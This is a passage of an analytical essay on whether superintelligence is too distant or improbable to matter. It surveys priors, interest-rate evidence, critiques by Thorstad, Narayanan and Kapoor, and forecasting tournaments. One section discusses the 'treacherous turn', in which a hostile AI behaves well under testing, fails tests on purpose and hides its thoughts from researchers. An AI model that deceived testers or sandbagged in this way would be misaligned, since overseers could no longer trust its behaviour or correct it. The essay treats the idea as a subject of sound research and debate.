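A sceptic might choose failed doomsday prophecies as the reference class. Suppose a historian lists 200 dated prophecies of doom, all of them false. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success on the next trial as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. That gives the next prophecy a chance of 1/202, or about 0.5%. But if a prophecy of human extinction had come true, no historian would be left to record it, so any list would show zero successes for such prophecies.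 Miller also took his date from the Bible, whereas people who predict superintelligence point to machines that engineers are trying to build. This class also concerns only whether a catastrophe will happen, and superintelligence could arrive and turn out well.

Technologies that researchers seriously pursued have a much better record. Researchers have achieved powered flight, nuclear reactors and the sequencing of the human genome, but not commercial fusion power or a cure for ageing. The success rate depends on who draws up the list, but any fair list will contain many successes, often after decades of failure. This class may be too generous. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that a prior for AI based on this class should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. A sceptic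 who finds it silly to plan for those can fairly ask why AI should be treated differently.

Superintelligence could also be a change in the rate of economic growth. Growth sped up dramatically when people took up farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, and again with the Industrial Revolution, roughly 250 years ago. Two changes in 10,000 years is a rate of 0.2% per decade. Yet the economist Robin Hanson has argued from the timing of past revolutions that another one is due. The estimate is higher if we count doublings of the economy instead of years. Suppose output doubled about once every thousand years under farming, or about ten times before industry. At 3% growth a year, the modern economy doubles about every 23 years, so ten doublings take 230 years. If the next change also comes after ten doublings, it should come about now.

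Two cases are far too few to tell which clock is right. Armstrong and Sotala also describe a test of Hanson's model against slightly different versions of history. If the Industrial Revolution depended on some accident, such as Luther's part in the rise of Protestantism, its date was an accident too and nobody should extrapolate from it. The model conflicted with many plausible assumptions of this kind. A new growth spurt might also come from something other than superintelligence.

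These answers are hard to compare because the questions differ. The failed doomsday predictions bear on whether a warning will come true, the technologies on whether a research goal will succeed, and the growth record on whether the world economy will change pace. The seriously pursued technologies are the best comparison for the arrival of superintelligence, because it is also something paid researchers are trying to build without knowing whether they can.

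### A prior that uses almost no evidence about AI

Tom Davidson turned that comparison into a number in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asks what probability someone should assign to human-level AI if they knew little more than that people had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not yet succeeded. He defines human-level AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

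In the simplest version of his method, each year of research is one attempt, modeled as drawing a ball from a bag that starts with one white ball and *m* − 1 black balls. Drawing the white ball means success. A black ball goes back in the bag with one extra black ball, because each year without success is a little more evidence that the problem is hard. The chance of success is 1/*m* in the first year and falls to 1/(*m* + *N*) after *N* failed years.

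To find the chance of success at some point in the next *n* years, first work out the chance of failing in all of them:

(*m* + *N* − 1)/(*m* + *N*) × (*m* + *N*)/(*m* + *N* + 1) × … × (*m* + *N* + *n* − 2)/(*m* + *N* + *n* − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels with the denominator before it, which leaves (*m* + *N* − 1)/(*m* + *N* + *n* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success:

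*n* / (*m* + *N* + *n* − 1)

If each year from 1957 to 2026 counts as a failure, *N* = 70. We still have to choose *m*, and it helps to translate *m* into the chance that the field would have succeeded in its first fifty years.

| First-year chance (1/*m*) | Success within the first 50 years | Success in 2027–2036 | Success in 2027–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 34% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 2.6% | 17% |
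| 1/1000 | 5% | 0.9% | 6% |

A person who thinks that about one in seven ambitious research programmes reaches its goal within fifty years should start by assigning a 2.6% chance to human-level AI in the next ten years.

The same arithmetic shows that the failures are weak evidence. With *m* = 300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of success from 0.33% to 0.27%. Simon's mistake adds almost nothing to that, because the seventy years already count the absence of human-level AI in 1985, which made his prediction wrong.

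The calculation gives only mixed support to the claim that superintelligence is too unlikely to matter. It makes arrival within any particular decade improbable. But to get the chance of human-level AI by 2100 below 1%, *m* has to be above about 7,250, which means thinking that the field had less than a 1% chance in its first fifty years. That is a very low estimate for a goal that serious researchers were pursuing. Superintelligence does need a further step beyond human-level AI, so its probability should be lower than the figures in the table. How much lower depends on how quickly one would follow the other, and the bag of balls cannot tell us that. (How low a probability has to be before people can ignore it is a separate question.)

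The method also ignores what AI can currently do. It would give the same answer in 2026 even if the best program could only play draughts, so it is a starting point to be adjusted in light of other evidence. It also treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, as equal to a recent year with vastly more researchers and computing power. Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) therefore also counts attempts by the amount of research and by the amount of computing. Its central estimate is about 8% by 2036, with plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. Counting by years alone with *m* = 300 would have given about 4%. For 2100, the central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

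The figures from the bag also depend on success being possible. Someone who thought in 1956 that there was a 20% chance that human-level AI can never exist should now cut the figures for *m* = 300 by nearly a quarter, rather than a fifth, because seventy years of failure have made impossibility slightly more likely.

Some readers reject the counting itself. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because nothing in the history of AI was clearly a "first trial", let alone one whose probability could determine those of all later trials. This is a fair complaint if the bag is taken literally, but the first-year chance can be based on a judgement about how often such projects succeed over decades, as in the table's second column. Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, wanted to count the people interested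 in AI instead of the years. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling, so a typical one should expect AI soon. That reasoning requires the strong assumption that we are random draws from everyone who will ever take an interest.

### The evidence from interest rates

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so their behaviour might be a better guide than the hunches of individual experts. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) point to a late arrival of AGI. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know. People who expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon have less reason to save now. When people save less, there is less money to lend, which raises real interest rates.

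A standard approximation is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ*g* + δ

where ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth rate they expect, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 1 and everyone became sure that growth would jump from 2% to 30% a year, the rate would rise by 28 percentage points.

Actual rates were far lower. Chow and colleagues noted that the US 10-year real rate was 1.6%, and that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021. They concluded that either AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it. By March 2026, the US 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest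 in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks such rates rule out explosive growth soon, but considers it quite possible later. He also says a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect.

The argument depends on interest rates rising when investors expect more from AI. *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) raises an early doubt, noting that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries despite bursts of high productivity. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests the link directly by looking at US government bonds around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when AI companies released major models. Yields, the annual returns bond buyers can expect, fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average.

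Their revised paper of July 2026, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and finds the same pattern. To check that it was not luck, they drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and counted how often the moves were equally large. The fall in yields was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once, but not over 30 days on either side. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. These releases looked like good news about AI progress, which the simple theory predicts should raise yields.

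Taken at face value, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or thought extinction or limitless abundance less likely. But economists have suggested several other explanations. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI could shift wealth to people who own risky assets, leaving the households that set the price of safe bonds with worse prospects. Kung, Paron and a co-author argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises the US government's tax revenue far more than its spending, which makes its debt safer and lowers yields. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone could download.

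Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Evidence from other markets is also inconclusive. They report that *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers high but very uncertain growth expectations from technology companies' spending on AI. If good news about AI can lower yields, low yields are weaker evidence of disbelief in AI than they seemed in 2023.

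Even if the original theory is right, low rates cannot rule out a moderate probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that within 30 years AI makes money useless, by killing everyone or by making everything free, and that nothing else changes before then. A bond that pays out in 30 years is then worth 10% less today, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points, which investors would surely notice. But Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by about three points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and monetary policy, and nobody could detect an effect of a third of a point within a rise that size.

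## Are there good reasons to think superintelligence is far off or impossible?

Few serious sceptics argue that superintelligence is impossible. Most argue that AI will improve more slowly than Bostrom expected, that current methods will stop producing progress, or that new technology takes decades to change the world. If they are right, superintelligence is unlikely to come soon. That is not yet a reason to ignore it, because even if it arrives thirty years later than forecast, it may still come within the lifetime of today's children.

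### Why growth in intelligence might slow down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the assumption that an intelligence explosion would keep accelerating until machines far surpassed people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence.

The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because compounding growth can still be slow. An intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take about three and a half centuries to become a thousand times greater. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion have in mind hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next four, the next two, and so on, all the doublings fit into sixteen months, because 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … never exceeds 16. One of Bostrom's models is hyperbolic in this way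 and grows towards infinity as it approaches a year and a half.

Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low prior and needs strong evidence. Fast growth often slows or stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. But a low prior also needs support, and most of that has to come from his other reasons.

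One argument against expecting superintelligence soon is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked: people catch the easy fish first, and after a while each catch takes hours. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The research needed to double the capacity of computer chips rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that handing the work to machines would not solve the problem, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard.

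The chip figures are less discouraging than they look. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled 21 or 22 times over that period, so with an eighteen-fold rise in research, each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. If machines did the research, and doubling their hardware doubled their research output, each doubling would increase the research available by 100% and the research needed by about 14%, so the next doubling would come sooner. Growth would slow down only if doubling the hardware added less than about 14% to the machines' research output.

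The same arithmetic applies to Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls as the system gets smarter. He supported this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. The correction is fair, but a 14% increase in effort per doubling is too small to stop the growth in Bostrom's model from being explosive, as long as intelligence keeps pace with hardware.

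Thorstad denies that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

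Whether progress looks like a straight line depends on the scale, though. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points higher than their opponent's is expected to score about ten times as much. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each decade. Neither scale measures how much AI research a machine can do, which is what an intelligence explosion would depend on.

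Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a job speeds up without limit and the last tenth stays just as slow, the whole job gets at most ten times as fast. For AI, the slow tenth might be mining materials, building chip factories or generating power. A bottleneck of this size would rule out infinite growth, but research that goes ten times as fast would still produce a decade of progress in a year.

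Finally, Thorstad points to limits on computer hardware. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat when engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But these limits apply to one way of building computers, and nobody has shown that they would stop AI near the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits at least human-level intelligence on very little power.

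Thorstad has softened his conclusion. In the working paper of the same title, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in the explosion. The published version calls them "undersupported" and recommends "low credence", without giving a figure. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but a reader who takes "low" to mean 5% may still think the possibility worth preparing for.

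### Superintelligence without an explosion

Even if growth never accelerates, superintelligence could still arrive. Thorstad himself notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would increase a thousandfold in twenty years. He does not count this as an intelligence explosion, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not depend on how fast a machine reaches it.

Thorstad approves of recent attempts to argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system could take over the world. A less powerful system might also be unable to destroy humanity, since even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not do so. And if the danger is distant, future generations may be richer, better informed and therefore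 better able to deal with it. The last point suggests that it is too early to act. The others are reasons to think catastrophe is less likely, but they do little to show that superintelligence itself is improbable this century.

Steady growth does require methods that keep working, and two well-known critics doubt that the current ones will. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he believes that an intelligent system also needs a model of the physical world so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in unfamiliar situations because they learn statistical patterns instead of abstract rules. He wants to combine them with programs that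 handle rules explicitly.

If LeCun and Marcus are right, larger language models will not become superintelligent, and forecasts that extend current trends give dates that are too early. But they object to a particular method. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually and is working on a different way to get there. Nobody knows how long the missing ideas will take to find, and language models may help researchers find them. Marcus has campaigned for government oversight of AI, so he does not treat his doubts as a reason to ignore the issue.

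### The slow spread of new technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the sceptical position its best-known recent form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" is not an insult here, as they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, because a new technology has to pass through several stages:

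- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns those methods into useful products.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

Each stage has its own speed limits. Diffusion is slow where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. Diffusion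 can also be slow where safety matters less. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked.

Innovation slows down when a system has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades, because letting cars learn from millions of real crashes would be too dangerous. The invention of new methods may also have limits, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold however fast methods improved, because both the benefits and the risks come mainly from putting AI to use.

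The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that such figures can mislead. A doctor who consults a chatbot once a month and one who relies on it for every patient both count as users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

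The reply is more convincing about AI companies. They are lightly regulated, skilled with AI and eager to use it, so the obstacles that slow hospitals down barely apply to them. If AI can do AI research, its capabilities could grow very quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy catches up slowly.

The AI Futures Project also argues that self-driving cars took so long only because today's AI needs vast amounts of data. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects a weakness that future systems may not share. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected in the comments that learners seem to do most of the right things without instruction, perhaps using reflexes that evolved long before motorcycles. An AI would have to acquire those abilities some other way.

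How much the slow view supports ignoring superintelligence depends on how confidently it is held. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe what they see as the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. Half the probability lies on each side of a median, so someone could share theirs and still give a 10% chance to superintelligence within fifteen years. They also don't claim that progress will stop at the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today, and they say they don't know what comes after it. They compare the task to planning at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when people could have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their view supports the claim that superintelligence is unlikely soon. Concluding that it can be ignored also requires assuming that the faster outcomes are too improbable to matter or that nothing done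 now would help.

### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence can't be measured across species on a single scale, so superintelligence can't be a point far along one, as people often picture it. They think power matters instead, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans gained most of their power from knowledge and tools, with little change in their biology, so in a sense modern people are already superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors. AI adds to those tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help.

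Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power. A program might be able to manage a bank's money better than any banker and still have no access to the accounts. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system for long, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting its aims to match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

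The objection about scales doesn't apply to Bostrom's definition, which requires only that a machine greatly outperform people in virtually every domain. One can check this domain by domain. The AI Futures Project cites a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, who used similar arguments to claim that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a snake can be much longer than a person and much thinner, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

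The comparison with people who have AI's help is a better objection, but chess is an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair is then no stronger than the program alone, and the human is in charge only in name. They expect few real tasks to be like this, because in many fields luck limits what anyone can achieve and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

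The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason why they would fall exactly at the human level. Forecasting improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and again when websites found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were already at the limit. The project concedes that forecasting may now be near its true limit. So the disagreement is about how many fields resemble chess, which only evidence from those fields can settle.

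### Can good behaviour show that a machine is safe?

If power is what makes AI dangerous, it seems sensible to test a system before giving it power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen as a normal part of business. For example, if a robot was told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and broke traffic laws to do so, it would not be given more important tasks.

Bostrom thinks such tests could fail because of what he calls the treacherous turn. A sufficiently intelligent machine with hostile goals would realise it was being tested and behave well until nobody could stop it. It would then pursue those goals.

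The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this with a debate about the existence of God. Suppose a deer burns to death in a forest fire and nobody ever knows. Its suffering seems to serve no purpose, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, so some philosophers conclude that such a God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to judge whether the suffering was pointless. They refuse to conclude that it was pointless just because it seems so, as Bostrom refuses to conclude that a machine is safe just because it seems safe.

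Critics say that sceptical theism leads to absurd results. For example, a sceptical theist who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree could not know whether to help, since the child's suffering may serve some greater good. Danaher suspects that the treacherous turn has a similar problem. Bostrom says that a hostile machine might also hide its intelligence by failing tests on purpose. If so, then for all anyone knows, Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz, was already superintelligent and waiting for its chance. Danaher sees two ways to respond. People can treat this result as absurd, drop the argument and keep trusting careful tests, or they can accept it, in which case they should worry even more than Bostrom does and shut down all AI research.

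A calculation shows why neither response is necessary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has hostile aims, and that a safe system always passes the tests. If a hostile system would always pass too, a pass leaves the chance of hostility at 10%. If a hostile system has a 50% chance of failing, a pass lowers the chance of hostility to about 5%. If it has a 90% chance of failing, a pass lowers the chance of hostility to about 1%.

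Good behaviour is worthless as evidence only if the machine can deceive us perfectly. Watson's engineers knew how they had built it and had no reason to think it could plan a deception, so its behaviour was good evidence. The same tests would be much weaker evidence about a machine far more intelligent than its testers.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and they can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. Bostrom expected researchers to try this, and thought that a clever enough machine would disguise its thoughts as well. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees might be Russian spies.

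The treacherous turn doesn't make hostility more likely. When passing a test provides no evidence, the chance of hostility stays at 10%, and that figure needs separate support, such as Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. But the argument does weaken the case for ignoring superintelligence until AI systems start behaving badly, because the most dangerous systems might not give that warning.

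Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the 10% is a guess. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, they think more observation would do little to settle the chance of nuclear war.

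The AI Futures Project doubts that the two kinds of risk are so different, and argues that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described what he called "base-raters", people who thought the worst predictions about COVID-19 were unlikely even though they could not say exactly why. The asteroid is also an odd argument for ignoring superintelligence, because astronomers responded to the 2% risk by taking more measurements.

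### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They report that at a workshop that July, they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI". Both sides use it for systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until roughly the time such systems exist, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

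They disagree about when it will come. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than they had estimated that April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

Despite this gap, both sides accept that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both think current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and governments should watch for one. So the best-known people who argue that progress will be slow do not think governments can ignore the prospect altogether.

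Narayanan and Kapoor also say what would count against their view, whereas defenders of the default view seldom say what would make them stop ignoring superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because better design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. But a footnote to the statement quotes them admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve itself. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

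### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI already does some of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its own work changed in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding tool, and the amount of code per person has risen eightfold.

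These are the company's own figures, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Suppose a researcher spends four hours out of ten writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The ten hours of work now take six and a half, so research speeds up by about 54%. Even if writing code took no time, research would speed up by only 67%, because the other six hours are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Some of the extra code may also be code nobody would have bothered to write before.

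*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such gains could sustain themselves. Its nine authors include Basil Halperin, who argued that low interest rates point to a late arrival of AGI. The paper models AI progress as a network of causes and effects, in which better AI leads to more research and more research leads to better AI. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in the effect when the cause changes by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

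For example, suppose that making AI 10% better raises research output by 5%, an elasticity of 0.5, and that every 1% of extra research output makes AI 0.8% better. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.4. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, and the total improvement levels off at about 17%. If the product were 1.2, the initial 10% would lead to a further 12%, then 14.4%, and each round would be larger than the last.

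Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, since AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. That kind of self-improvement could accelerate without producing superintelligence.

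This is good evidence that an explosion has not already begun, but weaker evidence that superintelligence is far off. Two of the researchers point out in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, that capabilities have grown rapidly over the past five years. That growth could continue without accelerating.

Acceleration may also be a late sign of self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1 they fade. Progress can be rapid even below 1, for instance because companies are spending more, so speed alone does not show that AI is driving its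 own improvement.

The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. If it is 1.1 and each development cycle lasts six months, the effect of a 1% improvement grows to only about 1.6% after five cycles, or two and a half years. That would be easy to miss while budgets and staff are also changing. To find out sooner, researchers would have to measure the feedback itself, including how well improvements carry over to the next system and how long each cycle takes.

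## How well have forecasts made under the default view turned out?

The default view, "ignore superintelligence for now", is advice and not a forecast, so nobody can score it directly. But people who gave this advice usually relied on forecasts, for instance that human-level AI was at least a generation away. Some of those forecasts can now be checked, as can some from people who expected AI to advance very fast.

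### Etzioni's survey of AI researchers

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was one of the few critics of Bostrom who collected data. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work in AI. The question was when people would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose the next 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

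Etzioni reported these results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he could count 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the fellows had been asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", and he thought the danger was serious. He and Dafoe wrote that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, so a headline calling it inevitable would have fitted the data just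 as well. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about danger. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity.

Etzioni answered that claims about the risk should rest on data, and that we would learn over time who was right about the details. All 80 fellows expected the first ten years to pass without superintelligence, and they were right. Nobody can score their other answers before 2041.

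Etzioni wrongly inferred from the fellows' late forecasts that superintelligence was no threat. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2400, but only the second could dismiss it as too distant to matter.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked 169 people the question about danger. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. From June to October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive arguments.

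Because forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward in 2022, the organisers asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from a post on the AI questions by Rose Hadshar and the Institute. "Extinction" includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

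| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

(In the two rows about AI, "experts" means the AI experts only.)

Among people with a proven forecasting record, the best-known low estimate of the danger is the superforecasters' 0.38%, about one chance in 260. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did little to change either side's estimates. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. This applies to the worried side too. The participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated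 how worried everyone else was.

Readers of the announcement also found reasons to distrust the experts' figures. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

Another reader pointed to a side experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of the chance of extinction that were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants much less, since they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even so, it is hard to put much weight on the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.1%.

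### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. The largest surprise came in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament ended, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

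Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Across all four results, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so by Bayes' theorem someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by almost four to one. The three benchmark results also favour the experts, but they add less evidence than three independent results would, because the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them. The experts still did badly, since they gave the gold medal only an 8.6% chance, or odds of about ten to one against.

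The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

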